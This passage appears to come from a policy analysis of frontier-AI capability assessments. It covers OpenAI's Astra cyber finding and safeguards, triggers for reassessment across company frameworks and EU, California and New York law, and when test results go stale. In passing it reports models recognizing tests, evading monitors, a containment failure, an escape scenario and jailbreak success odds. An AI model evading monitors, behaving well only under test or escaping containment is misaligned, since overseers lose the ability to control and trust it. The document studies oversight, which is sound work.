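Outsiders also can't tell how clear the result was, because OpenAI's description of the cyber tests doesn't include the scores that would suggest a model had reached a threshold. OpenAI does give such scores for its biology tests.

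### Whether OpenAI tested the model it had flagged

OpenAI used the name Astra throughout and never identified which version triggered the warning or which one the September finding was based on. The two versions were probably not identical. By September 1, the company had trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, and some of its other training had continued during August. The benchmark results published that day also came from a configuration for approved security users, which had fewer restrictions than the public version.

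For the decision about safeguards, this matters little, because a positive finding usually carries over to later versions.

The move from "may" to "meets" could reflect better evidence about the same model or real growth in its abilities. The difference matters to anyone who wants to learn how much a model changes during an assessment. OpenAI credits additional evidence and evaluations, which is plausible because its largest planned training run was on hold for most of the interval. The company could show which explanation is right by running the same browser and operating system tests on the saved August 6 version and publishing the results.

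### How much warning the trigger gave

If Astra had changed little since August 6, it was already at or very near the Critical level when the trigger fired, leaving OpenAI almost no safety margin. The warning still came before release, which protected the public, but staff would have been training and testing a model with these abilities under weaker controls for an unknown time.

Capability growth during the 25 days was probably a smaller problem than growth before them. At METR's recent rate, a model's time horizon would rise by about 15% in 25 days. Astra solved two and a half times as many of Irregular's real-world challenges as Sol. The two measures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that most of the increase happened between one model and the next, before anyone raised an alarm. Testing Astra's early checkpoints more often would have helped more than confirming the alarm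 faster.

The length of the interval is also a poor guide to how long testers need. Astra's two attacks on the browser ran for 41 hours in total, though preparation and checking would have added to that. OpenAI was moving work to more secure systems in the same weeks, so the tests may have had to wait for those systems rather than for expert time.

### Release and limits on access

OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing that the model met the threshold. The confirmed finding did not delay the release, because the company had been preparing safeguards for a Critical model since August 7. Its Safety Advisory Group advised that the safeguards were sufficient, and its leadership agreed.

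OpenAI released Astra in stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organizations in its Daybreak Access program received the model first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were due to follow within days. OpenAI restricted advanced cybersecurity work further, to a small group of testers, and planned to extend it later to more people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the company acknowledged these limits would block some legitimate defensive work.

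The public version had several layers of protection. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for Sol. Refusals alone would not be enough, because if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have an 83% chance of getting through at least once in 20 tries. OpenAI therefore added classifiers, stricter refusals for accounts it considers risky, and monitoring across conversations. The monitoring it had introduced internally as an interim safeguard became permanent when OpenAI extended it to all customer use of Astra with tools.

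OpenAI had to qualify some of the evidence for these safeguards after the release. On September 1, it reported that Astra never tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in tests that tempted it to do so. On September 9, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how those tests related to the model's training and to warn that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable. It would have been better to include that warning before customers had the model. Later that month, a containment failure led OpenAI to pause frontier training again.

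### The November update

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 with a new Critical assessment for cybersecurity, rather than relying on the September finding. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section on the evaluations behind that assessment, and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the conclusion that both models meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Sol as its efficient model for everyday work, so 11 weeks after the first confirmed case, the Critical level was no longer confined to the company's top model. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released at its High level for AI self-improvement.

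Outside testers also reassessed the biological risks. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an 18-day assessment, from first access on October 26 to a final report four days before release. One early variant, with OpenAI's external filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading DNA order screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all such requests. Both variants used the same underlying checkpoint, so the testers could tell that the safeguards had changed and not the model's abilities. In August, OpenAI had not given the public enough information to make that distinction about Astra.

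Independent evidence on hacking followed on December 1, when the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a simulated corporate network on all 12 attempts. The designers of the network, called Zero Energy, had not deliberately left a way in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that the September model succeeded 11 times before an infrastructure problem stopped its last attempt, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

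This is the best outside support for OpenAI's September conclusion, particularly the condition about complete attacks, but it came three months later and has limits. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was defending the network and a set-up error gave the model a head start. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a monitoring team that responded within an hour would have had time to interrupt it. Since both versions of Astra succeeded almost every time, the test can't show how much the November update added.

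Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the High level for self-improvement, but he doubts that its precautions would be enough when it mattered most. The new model showed more signs of recognizing tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors. He expects monitoring of the model's reasoning to lose most of its value soon, and he sees no plan to prevent this. His criticism weakens the evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, since a model that recognizes a test may behave well only while it is being tested. It does little to weaken the finding that Astra is dangerous, because a model can hide an ability more easily than it can fake a working attack.

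## What starts a new assessment

OpenAI carried out a full assessment for its November update of Astra, but no developer can do this after every change, because staff may alter a model or its tools every week. Developers therefore need rules for which changes call for a new assessment. A *re-trigger* is an event that calls for a new assessment after an earlier one has begun or ended.

### Five things a re-trigger can watch

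| What it watches | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Effective compute has risen fourfold since the last full assessment | Better scaffolding, and cheap post-training with large effects |
| Elapsed time | Six months have passed | A jump in capability soon after the last assessment |
| Test scores | A new version does much better on automated hacking tests | Skills the tests leave out, and gains after scores reach the maximum |
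| A change in the product | The developer adds web access, allows fine-tuning or releases the weights | Improvements that customers make in their own software |
| An incident | A model escapes from its test environment | Dangers that have not yet caused visible trouble |

A trigger based on training compute is easy to predict because developers plan their computing budgets well in advance, but it has become less informative. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it noted that it could now improve models "sometimes without major new training runs". Effective compute accounts for some of those gains, but staff have to run tests to estimate it.

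A calendar trigger works even when nobody has measured anything. Its weakness is that faster progress allows more capability growth before the set date, and the rate of progress may double without anyone changing that date.

Scores indicate danger more directly. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, staff compare a model in development with a "reference class" of similar models, and can test it further depending on how it performs against their expectations. For example, Meta would typically test a model for cybersecurity risks once it reaches a certain standard of coding. This is a sensible way to decide when to run expensive tests, as long as the general skill appears before the dangerous one.

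A product change is the only event on the list that the developer always knows about beforehand, because its own staff make the change. The developer therefore has little excuse for waiting until afterward to test.

Incidents come too late to prevent the first harm, but they can expose an assumption that no test had checked. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news account by 卜 of OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases in training, reports that discovering a problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security hole, should immediately trigger a plan to pause all affected training. Training should also stop automatically if staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time. Pausing while staff re-examine the case keeps the model's capabilities from growing during the new assessment, which none of the other triggers does by itself.

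### How Anthropic's rule changed

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for an evaluation after every fourfold rise in effective compute and at least every three months. Version 2, from October 2024, extended the three-month interval to six months.

In version 2.2, Anthropic measured the fourfold rise in effective compute by automated test scores, so its compute trigger was partly a score trigger. Both conditions counted from the last model to have had a comprehensive assessment, so a series of small updates could add up to trigger a new one. If four successive versions each raised effective compute by a factor of 1.5, the fourth would have about five times the effective compute of the last assessed model and would need a comprehensive assessment.

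Critics said that version 2 weakened the rule, and supporters replied that Anthropic still promised a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. That promise held only if Anthropic ran its routine checks on time, because nothing else in the text set a date for the assessment.

This table shows how much growth each version allowed between assessments, and therefore how much the longer interval mattered. It assumes that a new assessment starts when the first of the conditions is met, and it leaves out the time the tests take.

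| Yearly rise in effective compute | Growth allowed by version 1 | Growth allowed by version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 1.7 times, after three months | 3 times, after six months |
| 35 times | 2.4 times, after three months | 4 times, after 4.7 months |
| 81 times | 3 times, after three months | 4 times, after 3.8 months |
| 256 times | 4 times, after three months | 4 times, after three months |

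Version 2 weakened the rule at any plausible rate of progress, but because of the fourfold condition, the longer interval mattered less the faster models improved. That protection depended on Anthropic measuring effective compute accurately. For a released model that improved only through better scaffolding, the main safeguard was the time interval, which Version 2 doubled.

The dispute also covered the thresholds. The first policy referred to a 50% success rate on tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Version 2 replaced this with the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher. Critics thought a vaguer threshold would be easier to move as models improved. In Anthropic's defense, the tasks in the first policy were placeholders that the company expected to replace, and a score on a poor set of tasks would have been precise but not useful. The critics were still right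 that outsiders could check a percentage more easily than a judgment about whether a model can do a researcher's job.

Under version 3.4, which contains no multiplier, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis between its regular Risk Reports when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those it has publicly analyzed, or when it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks.

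These rules trigger publication but don't specify which tests Anthropic must repeat. Under the one clear condition based on use, the regular Risk Reports must cover any internal model that Anthropic is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research, even if its test scores look ordinary.

The baseline for comparison can also now rise with each release, because a model counts as publicly analyzed if Anthropic discussed the relevant risks in a system card. If Anthropic released the four versions from the earlier example and analyzed each in a system card, each new model would be only a 1.5-fold increase over the last one analyzed, and Anthropic might not consider any of the steps significant. The system cards would provide some scrutiny, but none of the releases would require a separate analysis of the fivefold rise.

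The regular reports are meant to catch this. Each one covers Anthropic's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. A model released just after that date could wait about seven months for its first Risk Report if the next report came six months after the last and no separate analysis was due. Effective compute would grow 3.6 times in seven months at the baseline rate and about 8 times at the 35-fold rate. Anthropic could fix much of the problem by setting a limit, even a rough one, on growth since the last full Risk Report, above which it would always publish a new analysis.

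### Google, OpenAI and Meta

Google reassesses a later version of a model only if the version's gains could also undermine the earlier case for the model's safety. This condition avoids full studies of harmless improvements, such as better translation, but staff have to judge how an improvement affects risk before they have studied it closely. Google can make this judgment easier by running lighter versions of its early warning evaluations first.

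Google's rule for starting a new assessment covers versions that it plans to deploy externally, and it checks for capability changes after post-training runs. A better scaffold built months later would not automatically prompt a check. Google uses monitoring after release to inform its analysis, but it sets no maximum time between full assessments.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework can require new testing when deployment conditions change significantly, even if the weights stay the same. Its examples of such changes are allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights and adding significant new features. The framework also covers major new agents that only OpenAI's staff will use.

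The framework covers incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) if they show "unexpectedly significant" gains in capability. OpenAI has to test an update to discover such a gain, so this condition works only alongside a routine check. Its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 describes such a check, in which OpenAI may run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model or has reason to think that a model's risks have materially changed. But "may" leaves OpenAI free to skip these evaluations, and a firm commitment to run a short set of tests on every update would take little effort.

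Meta has the most detailed list of product changes. It plans to publish a new preparedness report, as appropriate, when it releases an existing model with new tools, scaffolding or types of input that materially increase relevant capabilities. Another reason for a new report is a substantial rise in compute over the total used for the last version with a published report. Like Anthropic's version 2.2, this measures change from a fixed starting point, so small updates add up. Meta doesn't say how large a rise is substantial.

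Companies often try a new version on a small percentage of users before its official release, which can expose users to a version that hasn't been assessed. Meta will also make a preliminary assessment before such a trial if the version is reasonably likely to be more capable in a catastrophic risk area than earlier ones. Google, by contrast, may skip its critical capability assessment for a low-risk external deployment, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the responsible managers accept the remaining risk.

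| Framework | Compute | Time | Scores | Product or use | Incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Fourfold rise | Six months | Used to measure the fourfold rise | No separate trigger | No separate trigger |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No fixed amount | Report every three to six months | A judgment that a model is significantly more capable | Large-scale autonomous research brings an internal model into the next report | No separate trigger for an analysis between reports |
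| Google, version 3.1 | Model size is one input | No fixed interval | Benchmarks after post-training | First external deployment | Informs further analysis |
| OpenAI, both frameworks | No fixed amount | Six-month decision on updating reports | Unexpected gains | Fine-tuning, release of weights, major features | Can require an updated report |
| Meta, version 2 | "Substantial" rise | Regular internal-use assessments, with no stated interval | Performance against expectations | New tools, scaffolding or wider access | Can require an updated report |

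Anthropic's old rule was the easiest for outsiders to check, but Meta's and OpenAI's rules cover more of the ways a finished model can become dangerous. A good rule would combine the two approaches by listing the product changes that always require a test and setting a date by which the developer must test even if none of those changes has happened.

### When a second trigger fires during the first assessment

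In the earlier invented case, a model crosses its trigger on March 8, testers report on the March 1 snapshot on April 12, and managers decide on April 19. A newer version that has just finished reinforcement learning could also cross the trigger on March 29. The testers would then be three weeks into a five-week study of a model that the developer no longer plans to release.

They can finish the study and then start another on the newer version, or abandon it and restart with the newer version. They can also finish it and add a *bridging test*, a short comparison of the two versions that shows whether the first result still applies. The dates below assume that the same team does all the work, the bridging test takes one week, and managers need a week to decide.

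| Response | First decision | Decision on the newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Finish, then study the newer version | April 19 | May 24 |
| Restart on March 29 | May 10 | May 10 |
| Finish, then run a bridging test | April 26, or April 19 for the old snapshot alone | April 26 if the bridge is enough, May 31 if a full study must follow |

Restarting gives a full result for the newer version two weeks sooner than finishing the current assessment first. But managers learn nothing until May 10, nine weeks after the first alarm, and the developer has to rely on interim safeguards until then. The bridging test gives the earliest answer about the newer version when the change is small, but adds a week when it is large.

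For the bridge to work, testers must keep the first snapshot and all its settings. They would run the same automated tests on both versions, with the same scaffolding and token budgets, and then repeat the steps at which the first version failed. They should also sample other dangerous skills in case the new training had unexpected effects. As in the earlier margin formula, testers would add the growth expected before the next check to the measured rise and an allowance for error. The first result still holds if the total is smaller than the gap the full study found between the first version and the capability threshold.

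Suppose the full study estimates that the first snapshot has a quarter of the effective compute expected at the threshold. A bridging test then finds that the new version has 1.5 times the snapshot's effective compute, with a possible error of another factor of 1.5. The worst case is 2.25 times, well within the fourfold gap. After a second update of the same size, the worst case is 3.4 times. After a third, it is 5.1 times, which exceeds the gap, so the third update needs a full study.

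This works only if testers compare every version with the original snapshot. If they compared each update with the one before, they would find a worst case of 2.25 every time and could keep extending the original result forever.

Google came close to a bridging test in May 2025, when it repeated only some cybersecurity tests on its updated Gemini 2.5 Pro. A stronger version would also have included a few tests in each of the other risk areas.

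The result of the first study affects what the bridge needs to cover. If the study found that the old snapshot is over the threshold, that finding usually applies to the newer version too, so testers can spend their time on the next threshold up. If the study was inconclusive, a bridge can't make up for that, because testers don't know how far the old snapshot was from the threshold and can't compare the new growth with that distance.

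Testers are sometimes right to restart the assessment on the newer version. If the first study is only two days old, they lose little by switching. They should also consider restarting when the newer version uses a different pretrained base, since the two versions may then perform similarly on familiar tests but very differently elsewhere. If the developer has deleted the old version and no copy remains in use, a result about it has little practical value.

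Policies should also say which model a second trigger uses for comparison. Anthropic's version 2.2 compared new models with the last one that "underwent" a comprehensive assessment. If that means a finished assessment, every new checkpoint made during the assessment could cross the trigger again, because each would be far above the older model. If it means an assessment that has started, the comparison moves to the current snapshot when testing begins, and only a further fourfold rise counts. The second reading is more practical, but a developer that abandons the assessment must go back to comparing with the older model. Otherwise each restart would reset the comparison even though no assessment had been finished.

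### How restarting can mean never finishing

A developer that restarts after every new trigger gets a result only if a study can finish before the next trigger fires. Let effective compute grow by a factor of G each year, and let a study take D years. During the study, effective compute grows by a factor of G to the power D. With a trigger at every fourfold rise, the study finishes in time only if

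**G^D < 4, or G < 4^(1/D)**

For a six-month study, D = 1/2, so the limit is 4², or 16. If effective compute grows more than 16-fold a year, the next trigger always arrives before the study ends. For a three-month study, D = 1/4, so the limit is 4⁴, or 256.

| Length of study | Yearly growth above which it never finishes, with a fourfold trigger | The same, with a twofold trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4 times | 2 times |
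| 6 months | 16 times | 4 times |
| 3 months | 256 times | 16 times |
| 1 month | About 17 million times | 4,096 times |

If each new trigger cancels the study already under way, a study must finish before the next trigger fires. At Anthropic's illustrative baseline of ninefold annual growth, a six-month study would finish about seven weeks before the next fourfold trigger. At its historical estimate of 35-fold annual growth, the trigger would fire after 4.7 months and the study would never finish. A three-month study would finish in time at either rate with a fourfold trigger, but not at the higher rate with a twofold trigger. Making triggers more sensitive can therefore prevent studies from finishing.

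Steady growth gives a sharp limit, but real triggers also come from product changes and incidents, which happen irregularly. Suppose they arrive at random, on average once every M months, and testers restart each time. The average wait for a finished study of D months is then

**M × (e^(D/M) − 1)**

where e is about 2.72. If triggers come every three months on average, a one-month study takes about 1.2 months to complete, including restarts. A three-month study takes 5.2 months, and a six-month study takes 19. The testers would eventually get lucky, but the developer would have no reliable result for most of that time.

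Finishing every study avoids the trap. Testers should then start on the newest version and skip any others that appeared during the study, or they will build up a queue of old models. At 35-fold annual growth, a six-month study would describe a version with about a sixth of the current model's effective compute. That's a poor result, but it gives testers a fixed point for a bridging test and a measurement of how fast capability has grown.

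Anthropic encountered the underlying problem in its biological laboratory trial. A developer can respond by shortening studies or by pausing training to prevent new triggers. It could also allow one restart per alarm and require testers to finish the second attempt whatever happens. That rule would have little downside when studies take a month, and it would prevent the worst outcome when they take six months.

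### The European Union's rules

The European Union's AI Act uses training compute to decide which models bring extra duties for their providers. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Such a model counts as having *systemic risk*. Under Article 55, its provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and other security failures.

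Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will do so. Providers plan large training runs in advance, so the duty to notify can begin before training ends.

The provider can argue in its notification that, exceptionally, its model does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. This is difficult if the provider notifies the Commission before training ends, because it has no finished model to test and has to rely on forecasts and results from smaller models. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model keeps its systemic-risk status.

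Article 52 does not suspend the provider's duties while the Commission considers the arguments, and it sets no deadline for an answer. The presumption remains until the provider rebuts it, so the provider should assume that the duties apply in the meantime. This is the cautious default described earlier, and it means that a provider gains nothing by submitting a weak argument to buy time.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the compute threshold. After six months, a provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only for reasons that have arisen since the designation.

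The 10²⁵-operation threshold is a weak trigger for reassessment because a model crosses it only once. Doubling the compute of a model already above it does not create a new presumption. As algorithms improve, more capable models can also stay below a fixed threshold. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's illustration, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations a year later using about a third as many. The Commission has the power to change the threshold for this reason.

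Companies can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. To deal with later changes, signatories must choose trigger points for lighter evaluations and explain their choice. These points can depend on time, training compute, stages of development, user access, the compute used to run the model or the tools it can use.

The Code does not fix the numbers. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives a specific example, which METR does not present as its view of an ideal policy. Its hypothetical developer runs light evaluations each time effective compute doubles and after each post-training phase. It also runs them before giving new teams access to the model, adding tools or letting the model run significant internal operations. At 35-fold yearly growth, the compute trigger alone would start an evaluation about every ten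 weeks, which is manageable because the evaluation is light.

A company must complete a full assessment before it puts a model on the EU market. Signatories also have to update their Model Report, which sets out why they consider the model's risks acceptable, if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined those reasons. Further post-training, new tools, a new use or a serious incident can all do this, as can evidence that the original tests were wrong, even if the model has not changed.

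If the company itself makes a change that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment and report before offering the changed model on the market. This rule is useful when assessments overlap, because the company can keep developing a newer version but can't release it based on a study that no longer applies to it.

For its most capable models on the market, a signatory must also provide an updated report at least every six months, with three exceptions. OpenAI says in its framework that it need not update a report if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer". The Code's version of the first exception also requires that the model's tendencies and its access to tools and users have not changed, which matters more for a model whose scaffolding keeps improving.

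The second exception is reasonable to use once, but a company that is always about to release a stronger model could use it repeatedly and keep the old model in use without updating its report. A stricter version would let the company postpone the update by a month, then require it if the old model was still available.

Under the third exception, the company compares a new model with a reference model it already considers acceptable. METR's example requires the reference model to have completed its own full assessment, unless it was on the market before July 10, 2025. This prevents a long chain of models, each judged acceptable by comparison with the one before. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant light benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error, and must raise no new kinds of risk.

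That comparison can miss a real difference in ability if both models get nearly every benchmark question right or if the scores are noisy. METR's example also allows up to six months to find another reference, or complete full assessments, if the original reference loses its status. At the baseline rate, effective compute would triple in that time.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can cross the threshold after pretraining has finished. The threshold is ten times as high as the EU's. Leading models would take about 19 months to go from the EU's threshold to California's if training compute grew 4.2-fold a year, as Anthropic once estimated.

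A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. They must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to require a new report.

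The law therefore gives developers considerable control over what triggers a new assessment of their models. OpenAI's framework, which serves as its California document, gives examples of material changes but no clear test for when a model has been substantially modified. A company risks a penalty if it promises to reassess after every doubling of compute and then misses one, so it is much safer promising to reassess "as appropriate." Regulators could correct this incentive by setting a minimum list of changes that always require a new assessment, beginning with the release of weights and access to powerful new tools.

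SB 53 also applies to models before their public release. Every three months, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, unless they give the office another reasonable schedule. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. None of these deadlines requires a new capability test. Unless its own framework required a new assessment, a developer could report a model's escape on time and continue to rely on an assessment that the escape had called into question.

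Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, its rules on safety frameworks and on reports for new or substantially modified models closely follow California's. The main difference in timing is that developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. That is too short for a proper reassessment, so the first report will usually have to describe what happened and what the developer has restricted, with new test results to follow.

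## When a confirmed result is too old to act on

Between assessments, developers have to rely on aging results. A *stale result* is one that no longer supports the decision a developer is using it for, because the model, its scaffolding or its use has changed. Some results go stale within weeks while others hold for years, depending mainly on whether testers found the model to be over or under the capability threshold.

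### Why negative results go stale first

As capabilities grow, a positive finding becomes safer to rely on and a negative finding becomes less safe, because later versions of the model can usually do whatever the tested snapshot could, and may do more.

A positive finding about one model does not always hold for later ones. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives scores from a test of how well Anthropic's models can substitute for its researchers. Claude Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, but the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. The drop may be noise, and a developer should not remove safeguards because of one lower score.

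A more common problem is that a positive finding soon understates how far over the threshold the developer's models are. Suppose a developer has two thresholds, and reaching the higher one takes ten times as much effective compute. In January, its best model is just over the lower threshold. A successor reaches the higher threshold after 12.6 months at the illustrative baseline rate of ninefold growth a year, or after 6.3 months at the doubled rate of 81-fold growth. The developer's best model is still over the lower threshold, but the January finding also implied that it was under the higher one, which is no longer true.

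Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy dealt with this through a follow-up assessment, which required Anthropic to check the next threshold up while installing ASL-3 safeguards. For weapons, that threshold concerned substantial help for the weapons programs of moderately resourced states. Anthropic also had to add any further thresholds at which ASL-3 safeguards would be insufficient.

ASL-3 security did not have to stop state-sponsored programs that specifically targeted Anthropic, because Anthropic expected follow-up testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase those programs' ability to do harm. If later models did help such attackers, the security would be too weak even if every control worked as intended. Anthropic had to re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year. A yearly review is frequent enough to check that the controls still work, but much too infrequent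 to keep the follow-up result current, because effective compute grows ninefold in a year even at the baseline rate.

As capabilities grow in the months after an inconclusive result, it becomes harder for a developer to justify continuing without safeguards on the grounds that the evidence of danger is inconclusive. The same growth makes it easier to justify applying safeguards because a danger cannot be ruled out, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

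### Conditions for relying on an old result

A developer can keep relying on a negative result while four conditions hold. If any of them fails, nobody knows whether the model has crossed the threshold, and the developer should return to the interim safeguards it would use after an alarm.

The weights must be the ones testers studied, or the developer must have good reason to treat the new ones as equivalent. Staff can check whether the weights are identical by computing a digital fingerprint of the file when they take the snapshot and comparing it later. If the fingerprints differ, the developer has to justify the equivalence, though the models may still have the same level of ability. A compressed copy, for example, may behave almost identically to the original. Under METR's example framework, similar benchmark scores are not enough. The developer must also know of no difference in architecture,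 tendencies, safeguards or deployment that could foreseeably raise the risk. The claim fails if the new version does not pass a bridging test, or if staff cannot say what changed.

A confirmed result is too old to act on if the best scaffolding now available raises the original snapshot's score by more than the testers allowed for. It may also be too old if a customer's product does something the testers' scaffold could not. Test budgets go out of date too. In METR's example, testers run an agent until its performance levels off or the cost matches what a skilled person would charge for the task. If the price of running the model later falls, an attacker can afford to run the agent for longer than a test that stopped at the old cost limit.

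The developer's assumptions about who uses the model and what they can do with it must be correct. Access logs can show that they are not, for example because a new group of customers can fine-tune the model or because some traffic bypasses a filter. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025 but did not run those classifiers on the contractors' chats until April 2026. The models' abilities had not changed, but for eleven months the filters did not cover every user. A developer that checked only its written safeguards would have missed this.

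Finally, there must be no new evidence that the tests were unreliable. Staff may find test answers in the training data or a bug in the scoring, or outsiders may get much better results from the same snapshot. A model may also do something in a real incident that it failed to do in testing. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a similar problem with tests of whether models behave as intended: it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught them to do well on the benchmarks. Evidence against a test means that its result was unreliable from the start, so staff have to review every model they cleared with that test, including models that have not changed.

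### Calculating how long a result will last

Testers can estimate the life of a negative result with the same quantities that determine how early a trigger must fire. On a logarithmic scale, let D be the measured distance from the snapshot to the threshold, m the error allowance and g the growth rate. Let A be the time since testers took the snapshot. Then

**Remaining life = (D − m) / g − A**

Suppose the snapshot is 3-fold below the threshold in effective compute, and the error allowance is zero. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it triples in six months, because 3 × 3 = 9. If it grows 81-fold a year, it triples in three months, because 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. The result therefore lasts six months from the snapshot at the slower rate and three months at the faster one. If managers receive it two months after the snapshot, they have four months left at the slower rate and one month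 at the faster one.

Doubling the rate of progress halves the total life of the result, but it cuts the time left after the report by three-quarters, because the reporting delay stays the same. Faster reporting is therefore worth more when models are improving quickly.

Allowing for measurement error reduces all these figures, because the model may be closer to the threshold than the tests suggest. If its real ability could correspond to 1.5 times the measured effective compute, testers who measure a 3-fold distance to the threshold can count on only 2-fold.

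| Yearly rise in effective compute | Life from the snapshot, no error allowance | Left after a two-month delay, no error allowance | Left after a two-month delay, 1.5-fold error allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 6 months | 4 months | 1.8 months |
| 35 times | 3.7 months | 1.7 months | 0.3 months |
| 81 times | 3 months | 1 month | None |

In the last case, the result has expired before managers see it.

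The developer also has to start the next assessment well before the old result expires. In the earlier invented case, ten weeks passed between the snapshot and working safeguards. If a result lasts three months, the developer would have to take the next snapshot about three weeks after the previous one, while testers were still studying the previous one. If a result lasts six months, the next snapshot could wait about 16 weeks.

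The yearly rates are illustrative, but the same calculation works on measured scales. Suppose the threshold corresponds to tasks that take a person 12 hours, and the snapshot can complete four-hour tasks. At METR's recent pace of one doubling every four months, the time horizon would reach 12 hours in 6.3 months. The calculation assumes steady growth, so a switch to a new pretrained base could make the result out of date sooner.

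The growth rate also has to match the model in question. The figures above apply to the developer's newest version. If the weights of a released model stay fixed, only its scaffolding and token budgets can improve. If those improvements were equivalent to tripling its effective compute each year, the rate Anthropic once informally estimated for post-training, a 3-fold distance would last a year. After three months, the same result could be stale for the successor but still valid for the model that customers use.

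### What the dates on a report mean

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic gives each Risk Report a *coverage date* no more than 30 days before publication. The report may include more recent information, but Anthropic does not promise that this information will be complete.

A coverage date is different from a snapshot date. The coverage date limits how out of date the list of models can be, but the policy does not limit the age of the test results. A report could have a coverage date three weeks before publication and still rely on the previous year's laboratory study of an older model.

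Anthropic used the full 30 days for its latest report, which covered the period to July 15, 2026 and came out on August 14, according to The Next Web. Mowshowitz thinks this delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. His criticism is fair for a model close to a threshold, because effective compute grows by a factor of 1.44 in a month at the doubled rate. A month would matter much less for a model ten times below the threshold.

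External review adds to the delay. If reviewers receive the report on the day it is published and take the full 30 days Anthropic gives them, the public may not see an independent opinion until 60 days after the coverage date. Even tests run on the coverage date would be two months old by then, which is the delay used in the calculation.

Anthropic then has three to six months to publish its next report. With no error allowance, a 3-fold distance measured on the coverage date would run out five months after publication at the baseline rate, which is long enough for a three-month cycle but a month too short for a six-month one. At the doubled rate, it would run out two months after publication, before the next report on either cycle. A separate analysis could fill the gap, but only if Anthropic judged that a new model called for one.

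Anthropic currently sends the report to external reviewers within a week of submitting it to its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It hopes to move toward completing the external review before the board and Trust review the report. This would let outsiders influence the decision, but it could make the evidence a month older by the time the board sees it. Reviewers who already have ongoing access to the company could avoid much of that delay by starting before the report is finished.

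Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) was clearer about its dates. It described the risk as of early summer 2025, using evidence that mostly ran to August 20, when Anthropic finished the draft for reviewers. Readers could tell that later edits had not brought all the evidence up to date. Developers should also give the snapshot date for each important result, the estimated distance to the threshold and the growth rate they assumed, so that anyone can work out when the result will be too old to act on.

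### When the strongest model is internal

A developer's public evidence may be recent and still describe the wrong model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources, reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believed it would be safe to release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

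The concern is probably widespread, given how many sources report it. But employees are reporting impressions rather than measurements, so outsiders can't convert "far more powerful" into months of progress or a distance from a threshold.

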